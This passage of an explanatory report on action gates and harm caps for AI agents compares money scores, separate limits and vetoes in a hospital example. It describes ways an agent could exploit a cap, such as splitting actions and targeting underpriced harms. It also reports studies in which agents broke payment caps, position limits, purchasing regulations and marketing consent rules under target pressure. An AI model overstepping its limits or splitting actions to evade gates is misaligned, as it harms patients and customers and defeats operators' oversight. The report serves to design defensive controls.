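Dividing $50,000 by 0.01 deaths gives $5 million per death, and dividing by 100 records gives $500 per record. Compared with the prices the hospital chose earlier, its limits are lenient about deaths and strict about records. To match those prices while keeping the $50,000 limit, it would need limits of about 0.0035 deaths and 167 records, and action C would then fail.

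Several laws on advanced AI contain a similar pair of figures. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025; full text in the AGORA document archive) requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

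New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. It also excludes a fall in a company's share value from property damage. Illinois adopted a nearly identical definition in July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The laws' thresholds of $1 billion in property damage and 50 deaths or serious injuries work out to $20 million per person, somewhat above the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per death. But the laws count a serious injury the same as a death, while the department values a serious injury at about $1.5 million. At that value, 50 serious injuries would come to about $75 million, less than a tenth of the property threshold.

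The drafting history gives another reason to doubt that legislators meant $20 million as the price of a life. An earlier version of the California bill, described in a 2025 committee analysis for the California State Assembly, set the threshold at more than 100 people, with the same $1 billion for damage, which implies $10 million per person. By the hearing on 11 September, the figure was 50 people, which doubled the implied amount. Legislators more likely wanted the law to cover smaller disasters, and saw no need to change the amount for property, than decided that a life was worth twice as much.

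New York's original act also had a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion, as PYMNTS reported. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought several definitions closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Ease of compliance is a good reason to copy another state's number, since companies find it easier to comply with one definition than with two, but it is unrelated to the value of a life.

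The American military has used such thresholds for much longer. The Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) sorts hazards in weapons and other equipment into four categories. A hazard belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the harms listed there. The table leaves out the standard's entries for environmental damage.

| Category | Harm to people | Money lost |
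|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one day of work | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no days of work | Less than $100,000 |

The lower limits of the categories imply rates of $10 million for a death, about $333,000 for each person hospitalized and $100,000 for an injury that causes a lost day of work. The death figure is close to the $9.1 million that the Department of Transportation used in 2012. That may be a coincidence, because the military standard's previous edition in 2000 suggested a threshold of only $1 million. The 2012 edition lists higher dollar values among its changes, but consumer prices had risen by only about a third since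 2000, so inflation can't explain a tenfold increase.

These categories are also too broad to put a price on a death. The standard puts one death in the same category as 500 deaths or the loss of a $2 billion aircraft. It combines the category with the hazard's probability to get a risk level, which determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk. Requiring a general to sign for both a $10 million loss and a possible death doesn't mean that the two are equally bad. Similarly, the thresholds in the state laws determine which risks a developer must plan for, and they don't permit a developer to cause fewer deaths than the threshold.

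A threshold in an action gate is closer to a price because it decides whether the agent may act. Under the managers' limits, the gate blocks a loss of $50,001 but allows 0.01 expected deaths. That would be hard to defend if the hospital valued a death at $14.2 million, since 0.01 expected deaths would then equal a loss of $142,000. But the finance director might have set a low dollar limit to catch fraud, while the medical director relied on nurses to catch most treatment mistakes. The ratio between the limits would then reflect the hospital's other safeguards as well as its values. The hospital should calculate its implied rates and ask the managers to explain any that look wrong, without assuming that a limit must change. The same caution applies to the exchange rate implied by Nagaraj and Lee's limits.

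### Letting the worst harm set the level

Another way to avoid a common unit is to grade each harm in words and use the worst grade. The US government does this for its computer systems under NIST's 2004 *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199). Officials separately rate the harm that would result if a system lost its confidentiality (someone reads the data), its integrity (someone changes it) or its availability (nobody can use it). A low rating means a limited adverse effect, a moderate rating a serious one, and a high rating a severe or catastrophic one. The highest of the three ratings becomes the rating for the whole system, a method that *Selecting Security Control Baselines* calls the "high water mark".

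A system with one high rating and two low ones is rated high overall, while a system with three moderate ratings is rated moderate. A money score could easily reverse that order. FIPS 199 doesn't contain enough information to calculate an implied exchange rate, because its ratings have no dollar amounts. But it lists both major financial loss and loss of life as examples of high impact, so an agency that decides how much financial loss counts as major sets its own rate.

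The rule works well for choosing how strongly to protect a system, since an attacker needs only one weak point. It works less well for checking an agent's actions, because FIPS 199 rates how bad a failure would be regardless of how likely it is. Action C could kill a patient, so it would get a high rating even if the risk were one in a trillion. Much of what the hospital does would get a high rating for the same reason.

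Owiredu-Ashley's seven-level scale also grades an attack on an agent by its worst action, but it puts the kinds of harm in a fixed order. Giving someone new access ranks above affecting another person, which ranks above doing something irreversible to the user's own data. A separate top level covers chains of actions that get steadily worse. Because the order depends on the kind of harm, not its size, an attack that permanently deletes all of a user's private files gets level 3, while one that sends an outsider a single unwanted calendar invitation gets level 4. This order is acceptable for comparing attacks in a test, but a hospital would need to consider how much damage each action did.

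### A mixed rule for the hospital

The hospital can combine these designs, using vetoes for grave or irreversible harms and a money score for the rest. One version would be:

1. Block the action if it adds more than a one-in-a-million risk of death for any patient.
2. Block it if it has more than a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing two or more patients.
3. Block it if it has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing more than 1,000 records.
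4. Otherwise, price all its harms. Allow it if the money score is $75,000 or less, and send it to a person if the score is higher.

The table applies three rules to the hospital's proposals. "Money only" counts each death as $14.2 million and each record as $300, and applies the $75,000 cap. "Limits only" uses the managers' three limits (0.01 deaths, 100 records and $50,000) and a maximum added risk of one in a million for each patient. It leaves out daily and yearly totals, and it assumes that the patients' risks in action C are independent.

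| Proposed action | Money only | Limits only | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: write off invoices | Passes at $60,000 | Blocked, $60,000 is over the limit | Passes at $60,000 |
| B: send records to vendor | Passes at $60,000 | Blocked, 200 records is over the limit | Blocked, 1% chance of exposing 20,000 records |
| C: change reminder | Passes at $56,800 | Passes with 0.004 deaths | Passes at $56,800 |

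The first two rules give different answers here only because their thresholds are set at different levels. Each proposal does only one kind of harm, so separate limits that matched the cap ($75,000, 250 records and about 0.0053 deaths) would give the same answers as the cap, and all three proposals would pass. Keeping the harms separate changes the outcome only when an action does more than one kind of harm. For example, the earlier action that used 90% of every limit passes under limits only, but its $199,800 score fails under both money only and the mixed rule.

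The mixed rule gives a different result for B because it depends on the worst case as well as the average. The email that was certain to expose 200 records would pass with the same $60,000 score, since it couldn't expose more than 1,000. The veto also removes the need to settle the price of a record for large batches, because the gate blocks B whether that price is $3, $300 or $3,000.

It doesn't end the argument about B, however, because the outcome now depends on the estimated chance of a leak. If the vendor persuaded the hospital that the chance was 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 100, the veto would no longer apply, and B would pass easily with 10 expected exposed records and a score of $3,000. The hospital would need evidence for that probability from someone other than the vendor.

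C barely passes. Its risk per patient is exactly at the maximum, and if the risks are independent, its chance of killing two or more people is about 1 in 125,000. If one shared fault could kill 40 patients, that chance rises to 1 in 10,000 and the gate blocks the change. The money cap effectively limits total deaths, so the version of C for 40 million people would fail even with independent risks.

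The hospital can use vetoes for the harms whose prices are least reliable. The price of a leaked record could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the leak is permanent, whereas a $60,000 loss is already in dollars and the hospital can recover from it. Vetoes also suit harms that fall heavily on a few people, because a total doesn't show how the harm is distributed. The hospital could add vetoes by type of action, using classes like those in Chen's gate. But if it adds too many, the gate will block so much useful work that staff look for ways around it.

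The hospital should measure what a veto costs. Suppose that after the gate blocks B, staff make the transfer themselves through a more secure system. This costs an extra $30,000 and cuts the chance of a leak from 1% to 0.1%, so the expected exposure falls from 200 records to 20. The hospital pays about $167 for each expected exposure it avoids, which is less than its own price of $300 a record. If the secure transfer cost an extra $90,000, the hospital would be paying $500 a record. It might still want the veto because of the danger of one huge leak, but its managers should know that they are paying more than the price they chose.

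The mixed rule won't satisfy people who object to any price on a death, because step 4 still prices the risks that the vetoes let through. The hospital could leave deaths out of the score and rely on the vetoes and a yearly maximum. Action C would then score $0, and the gate would allow it even if it saved the hospital only a few dollars. Pricing the remaining risk makes the agent use up part of its cap whenever it puts patients in danger, so the objectors would have to choose between a price they dislike and a score that leaves out small risks of death.

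## How an agent can exploit a cap, and what prevents it

The mixed rule works only if the gate's estimates are about right for the actions the agent proposes. An agent that gets credit for finished work may drift toward actions whose harm the gate underestimates, even if it doesn't understand the gate. If the agent keeps trying different ways to finish a task and the gate blocks the ones that look harmful, the ones that pass will disproportionately be those it underestimates.

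A cap has four main weaknesses: prices can be too low, a small average can hide rare disasters, an agent can split a large action into small ones, and it can treat a price as permission to cause harm.

### Harms with too low a price

Suppose the hospital gives its agent a monthly cap of $100,000 and measures the agent's work in task points. Sharing records with outside services saves time and earns 2 points for each record exposed. Refunds settle complaints and earn 1.2 points per dollar. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the hospital prices an exposed record at $1 when the real harm is $10.

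The agent gains 2 points for each dollar of the cap it uses on records and 1.2 for each dollar it uses on refunds, so it uses the whole cap on records.

| Agent's choice | Records exposed | Refunds | Task points | Money score | Real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds only | 0 | $100,000 | 120,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Records only | 100,000 | $0 | 200,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Best mix with a limit of 5,000 records | 5,000 | $95,000 | 124,000 | $100,000 | $145,000 |

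The money score is the same in every row, so it gives the hospital no warning. The harm it misses is:

missed harm = records exposed × (real harm per record − price per record)

A separate limit of 5,000 records cuts the missed harm from $900,000 to $45,000. The limit works even if nobody knows the real harm. If exposing a record did $100 of harm, the agent would do $10 million of harm without the limit and $595,000 with it. But if $1 per record was the right price, the limit only blocks exposures that the cap was right to allow, and the hospital loses 76,000 points of useful work.

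The damage a wrong price does depends on how much the agent gains by exploiting it. The agent prefers exposing records to giving refunds as long as a record is priced below 2 ÷ 1.2, or about $1.67. At $1.60 it exposes 62,500 records and does $625,000 of harm. At $1.70 it exposes none, even though that price is still far below the $10 of harm each record does. The hospital can do this calculation for every harm on its list, including those whose real cost it can't settle, and check most carefully any price that makes a harm the agent's largest gain per dollar.

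An agent that maximises its points avoids the harms a hospital has overpriced and spends its cap on the underpriced ones. The hospital's pricing errors would tend to cancel out if the agent's actions were a random mix, but they don't when the agent selects actions this way.

Factories exploited a single scale in a similar way under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Companies in developing countries could earn credits for cutting greenhouse gases, and the rules counted every gas as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. One ton of HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant, counted as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. In 2007 the legal scholar Michael Wara estimated that destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million and earn credits worth €4.7 billion. Refrigerant makers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, so they had a reason to produce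 extra waste gas and destroy it.

The rules for developing countries limited the credits to a fixed share of a plant's refrigerant output, which works like the limit of 5,000 records. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that plants under a related scheme in Russia raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the extra. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

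The exchange rate between the gases was scientifically reasonable. The problem was that factories were paid far more to destroy the gas than destruction cost, so a factory could profit by creating a harm and then removing it. The hospital's money score avoids this problem because it counts losses and ignores gains. If the hospital gave its agent extra budget for every risk it removed, the agent could create risks to remove.

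### Rare disasters behind a small average

Suppose the agent proposes a change to the payment system that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000, so the change passes the $75,000 cap. The mixed rule's vetoes don't apply because they cover only deaths and records. Three such changes fit within the $150,000 daily cap. If the agent made three every day, the hospital would have about a 10% chance of losing $500 million within a year.

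The agent's record would probably look excellent until a disaster occurred. In nine years out of ten there would be no disaster, and the agent would have finished more work than a careful one. A hospital that rewarded agents for past results would select for this behaviour.

Banks have a similar problem with a common limit called value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small probability, such as 1%. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how a trader would behave who wants the best expected result and must respect such a limit. Suppose the trader starts with $100 and must finish with at least $90 in 99% of cases. The best strategy divides the possible outcomes into three groups:

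- In good markets, the trader invests much as anyone else would.
- In moderately bad markets, the trader pays for enough protection to finish with exactly $90.
- In the worst 1% of markets, the trader has no protection at all.

The limit doesn't require protection against the worst markets, which is the most expensive kind. The trader also has less money left in those markets because they spent some on protection against moderately bad ones. The probability of a large loss stays within the limit, but large losses are larger than they would have been without it.

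Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses instead of their probability. In their model, a trader under that limit loses less in bad markets than a trader with no limit. Their result is mathematical and assumes that traders can buy protection against any outcome. A later paper, *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, found that the problem is milder when prices can jump suddenly, because the trader then moves closer to insuring against everything. It also found that traders who underestimate the jumps fail to stay within the limit.

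The hospital's vetoes have the same form as value at risk. One blocks any action with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing more than 1,000 records, but it doesn't account for how many more. A transfer with exactly a 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing 200,000 records passes that veto. Its expected loss is 200 records, or $60,000, so it passes the money cap too. The gate blocks Action B, even though it has the same score and its worst case is one-tenth as large.

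The tail charge described earlier adds 5% of the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes. It would double the payment change's score to $100,000 and block the change. But it doubles the score of every loss rarer than 1 in 20, whatever the loss's size. If the chance of the $500 million loss were 1 in 15,000, the score would be about $67,000 even with the charge, and the change would pass.

A better remedy is to set a maximum for the worst possible loss, however unlikely. The hospital could require a person to review any action that could expose more than 20,000 records or cost more than $20 million. Staff can usually work out the worst case from what the agent has permission to reach. They can't check the probability that way, and even 30,000 similar changes without a failure would only just support a claim that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the payment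 change would have an expected loss of $500,000, more than six times the cap. The maximum will delay some large, safe transfers, so the hospital needs enough staff to review them.

### Splitting one large action into small ones

An agent can get around a limit on single actions by splitting one action into several. The veto blocks action B because of its 1% chance of exposing 20,000 records. If the agent sends the records in 20 batches of 1,000, no batch can expose more than 1,000 records, so the veto never applies. Each batch scores $3,000, and the total of $60,000 fits within the daily cap.

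Splitting the records into batches is evasion if every batch goes to the same vendor, because one break-in still exposes all 20,000 patients. If the batches go to 20 unconnected vendors, a single break-in can expose only 1,000 records, and the exposure of all 20,000 patients becomes much less likely. The veto should therefore count all the records a vendor holds instead of the records in each transfer.

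*Insuring Every Action* tests whether splitting a payment can get around a gate that charges each action to a budget. A $500 refund needs a reserve of 675, so the gate blocks it when the budget is 500. But the original version of the gate lets small payments through without charging them to the budget, so ten $50 coupons can pay out the same $500. Chen scripted this test to probe the gate's rules, so it doesn't show how often an agent would try splitting a refund.

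The revised gate adds up payments to the same customer over a rolling period and charges for the total:

reserve = 1.5 × (total paid − $50), or zero if the total is $50 or less

A $500 refund counts as 1.5 × $450, or 675. Ten $50 coupons also come to 675, because the first adds nothing and each of the next nine adds 75. But if the gate approved the coupons one at a time, a budget of 500 would cover the first seven, and $350 would go out before the gate refused the eighth. The revised gate therefore totals the whole set before any coupon goes out, and refuses it because 675 is more than 500. This works only when the gate can identify the coupons as a set. An agent that decides on each coupon after seeing the last one approved would still pay out $350.

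A companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves a general result about charges of this kind. Let E be the total exposure so far, such as dollars paid to one customer, and let Φ(E) be the reserve for that total. The gate charges each new action the difference it makes:

charge = Φ(E after the action) − Φ(E before it)

When the gate adds these charges, each intermediate value cancels because it is added once and subtracted once. The sum is Φ(final E) − Φ(starting E) however many steps the agent takes, so splitting an action can't reduce the total charge.

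The proof needs two assumptions. First, every action that adds to the total must pass through the gate, which must update the total before it prices the next action. Second, the agent's past actions must affect the risk only through that total. The risk may also depend on outside conditions, but not on ones the agent can reset by opening a new session, relabelling an action or working through another agent. The paper acknowledges that simple designs fail the second assumption by default. The theorem covers only one running total, so an agent could still spread its actions over several. To prevent that, the operator has to combine the totals of agents, accounts and companies under common control, and use rolling periods instead of fixed ones. With a fixed daily cap, the hospital's agent could spend $150,000 just before midnight and another $150,000 just after.

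The gate also undercharges when it misclassifies an action, so it should classify actions by their effects rather than their names.

### Several agents and one shared cap

Splitting can happen across several agents even if no single agent does it alone. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a customer service department in which five agents (support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation) handled successive complaints from one customer. Each agent could pay up to $20 without approval. The employee handbook limited each customer to $40 a quarter, but no software enforced this cap. The simulated customer kept asking for money without mentioning earlier payments.

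The agents broke the $40 cap in 48 of 60 episodes. In 47 of those 48, several agents together exceeded it through payments that each agent had permission to make. Average payouts were about $63 when the agents were under mild pressure to meet their targets and $72 under strong pressure. Each of the ten models in the study broke the cap in two to six of its six episodes.

These results don't show that the agents intended to evade the cap. In 33 of the 48 breaches, the agent whose payment crossed $40 could already see the earlier total. In one episode, the billing agent saw that the customer had received $40 and paid another $10, and then the service recovery agent saw $50 and paid $15. Ma and colleagues describe such cases as informed noncompliance. But the limit was in a handbook that the agents had to search for, so an agent could see the total without knowing the limit. The agents had searched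 the policy in only six of the breaches, and acknowledged the cap in one.

The simulation also gave the agents strong reasons not to check the payment history. Checking took six simulated minutes, and their targets for closing a ticket were six to ten minutes. Paying the customer enough raised the satisfaction score. An agent could therefore break the cap by doing its job as the simulated company measured it. The hospital would suffer the same loss whether its agents broke the cap deliberately or while trying to meet their targets, and the remedy would be the same. After Ma and colleagues used AI agents to diagnose the failure and repair the workflow's controls, the cap held in all 20 new episodes, though they tested the repair with only one model.

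### A price read as permission

People sometimes respond to a price by doing more of what it was meant to discourage. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day care centres in Haifa, Israel (Fines and Fees Justice Center summary, *A Fine Is A Price*). Six centres introduced a fine for lateness and later dropped it, and the other four never had one. Lateness rose when the fine began and didn't fall when it ended. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

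A cap might have the same effect on an AI agent that knows the prices. If an agent is told that each exposed patient record uses $300 of its budget, it may decide that the task is worth exposing a record, whereas it might have refused if told never to expose one.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested a similar idea in August with twelve language models acting as purchasing assistants. A state regulation required environmentally certified vendors for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. The researchers varied the fine and the chance of an audit, and ran each combination 25 times. The table covers the version in which the regulation "requires" certified vendors.

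| Model | Chose a certified vendor, no fine mentioned | Unlikely audit, $2,400 fine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% |
| Five others | 100% | 100% |

With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100%. Okamoto and colleagues say that penalty information reduced compliance in every model, but in this version it didn't change in five of the twelve. With only 25 runs for each figure, the drops of 4 to 12 points may also be due to chance. Compliance fell sharply in some models that had barely reacted when the prompt mentioned a regulation without saying what it required. With that prompt, the small fine cut Kimi K2.5's compliance from 93% to 40% and Grok 4.1 Fast's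 from 60% to 8%.

The experiment doesn't establish that the models treated the fine as a price. The prompt that included the small fine also described an audit as unlikely, which alone could have caused the drop. Most of the twelve models were open-weight, and none was among the strongest available at the end of 2026. Still, some models clearly treated a rule as less binding once they had the figures to calculate the cost of breaking it.

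For models that react this way, Okamoto and colleagues advise leaving the size of the fine out of the instructions. The hospital can similarly keep its exchange rates inside the gate and tell the agent in plain commands what it must not do. This only partly solves the problem, since an agent could infer the approximate rates by watching which proposals pass. Commands can also fail under pressure. When the prompt didn't say what the regulation required and the fine was small, an urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9% or less. Adding an order to obey the law regardless of what the user asked brought only one model back to 100%.

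### Limits that give way under pressure

An agent may refuse a request to break a limit and then break the same limit on its own while trying to meet a target. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, found this in a simulated investment fund with a limit on its position in risky assets. None of the eight models made a trade above the limit when a user asked for one outright. But when the models had only a target for returns, one broke the limit in 92% of its trades, another in 94%, and two more in over 30%.

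The researchers then ran the fund for 30 periods and raised the target every ten periods. All eight models kept to the limit for the first ten. Once the target was higher than any permitted trade could reach, they broke the limit in 87.5% of trades on average. In matching runs where the target stayed the same, no model broke the limit. Much of the behaviour therefore came from the target, which the operator sets. If a hospital tells its agent to send 20,000 records a day but sets a limit of 5,000, the agent can't follow both instructions.

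When several limits constrain an agent, the operator's data can determine which one it relaxes. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager whose agent had to email performance updates. The agent could lawfully email only current clients who qualified as professional investors and had agreed to marketing. A manager kept complaining that the agent had reached too few people, though no message gave it permission to widen the list. Voroshilov ran the test with different contact databases.

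| Database | Eligible contacts | If the agent drops the investor rule | If it drops the consent rule | Rule it relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few eligible contacts | 14 | 94 | 140 | Investor rule |
| Very few consents | 8 | 19 | 140 | Consent rule, in all 15 runs |

Voroshilov concludes that the agent breaks whichever rule gains it the most contacts, regardless of the rule's legal importance. The first row contradicts this, because the agent could have had 140 contacts by ignoring consent but settled for 94. It may have preferred to respect consent until breaking the other rule gained too few contacts. In either case, the same agent broke a different rule when the records changed, so tests at one hospital may not predict which rule it will break at another.

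After six complaints from the manager, the agent emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs when its instructions described the job vaguely, but in only 4 of 15 when they listed the three conditions. Even then, it searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs. A check before each email stopped every unlawful message, even with vague instructions. But with the check alone, the agent kept proposing emails that were refused, took about twice as many steps as with all of Voroshilov's controls in place, and in two runs reached nobody. The hospital should therefore both tell its agent the limits and enforce them, but it can withhold the prices. Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advice on AI governance and tested these controls on only one model.

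### Which weaknesses separate limits share

The $40 cap, the maximum position and the marketing rules were separate limits, and the agents in these experiments broke them because no software enforced them. An action gate would have stopped many of the breaches. But even a gate that enforces separate limits perfectly has some of the weaknesses of a money cap.

Separate limits reduce the damage from a wrong price the most, because a limit of 5,000 records applies no matter what price the hospital puts on a record. But the hospital can still set the limit too high. With a limit of 100,000 records, the agent in the earlier example could do the same $1 million of harm. Separate limits also don't account for combined harm, so the earlier action that used 90% of each of the three managers' limits would still pass.

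A limit on average harm doesn't guard against rare, very large losses. A 1-in-10,000 chance of exposing a million records has an expected loss of 100 records, so it passes the privacy officer's limit of 100. If the limit applies to each action separately, an agent can also avoid it easily by splitting an action. It could divide action B into two transfers with 100 expected exposed records each, and both would pass.

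A limit may be less likely than a price to seem like an offer, because it puts no price on an additional record. But an agent could still treat 5,000 records a month as an allowance to use up. None of these experiments directly compared limits with prices. A veto leaves the agent less to bargain over because it forbids the action entirely.

### Checks an operator can run

The agent should not supply the estimates that decide whether it may act. The database can count the records in a transfer, and the payment system can report how much a customer has already received. If a probability has to be judged, a person or a separate model that gets no credit for finished work should judge it. The hospital can compare the estimates with what happened. If the gate approved 1,000 transfers at a 1% risk of a leak, about ten should have leaked. If 30 did, the gate has been charging a third of the right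 amount. This comparison is useful for common risks but can't confirm a risk of 1 in 10,000.

The hospital can also look for mispriced harms before its agent finds them. It could run a test agent in a simulated copy of its systems, reward that agent for doing as much damage as possible within the cap, and have staff review the actions the gate allowed.

Totals should cover all agents and all sessions. A single ledger could record what each patient, vendor and system has been exposed to over the past day, month and year. The gate has to reserve an action's share of the cap before the action starts. Otherwise two agents could check the ledger at the same moment, see the same $60,000 remaining, and each use all of it.

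The log should keep each action's harm vector as well as its money score. If the hospital discovers that a record is worth $10 instead of $1, it can reprice everything the agent has done and find the $900,000 of harm it missed. A log of money scores alone would show only the $100,000 total, not whether it came from refunds or records. The log should also include refused proposals and searches. When the rules were stated, Voroshilov's agent looked for ineligible contacts in every run but emailed them in only four, so a log of sent emails would have missed most of the warning signs.

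Reading the agent's explanations also helps, but it can't replace checking each action. In the purchasing study, the explanations for 96% of the violations mentioned the regulation, so a reviewer could have spotted them. The models that most often broke the rule without mentioning it, Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash, were among the four most compliant overall. A hospital that chose its model for compliance could end up with violations that are rarer but harder to notice.

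Finally, the gate should check the mix of harms from the start of the month and alert someone when one dimension makes up an unusually large share of an agent's score. In the example with underpriced records, records used the whole cap. An alert set at 60% of the cap would come only after the agent had exposed 60,000 records and done $600,000 of harm. If records normally make up 10% of the agent's score and they make up 90% of the first $5,000, the early check raises an alert after 4,500 records. The alert should compare each agent with its own past, because heavy use of one dimension can be innocent. A billing agent, for example, will use nearly all of its cap on dollars. Staff should watch most closely just after somebody raises the agent's targets. In the investment experiment, most of the models went from no breaches to breaking the limit in at least 90% of trades as soon as the target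 was out of reach, so an alert that waited for a gradual rise would have missed the change.
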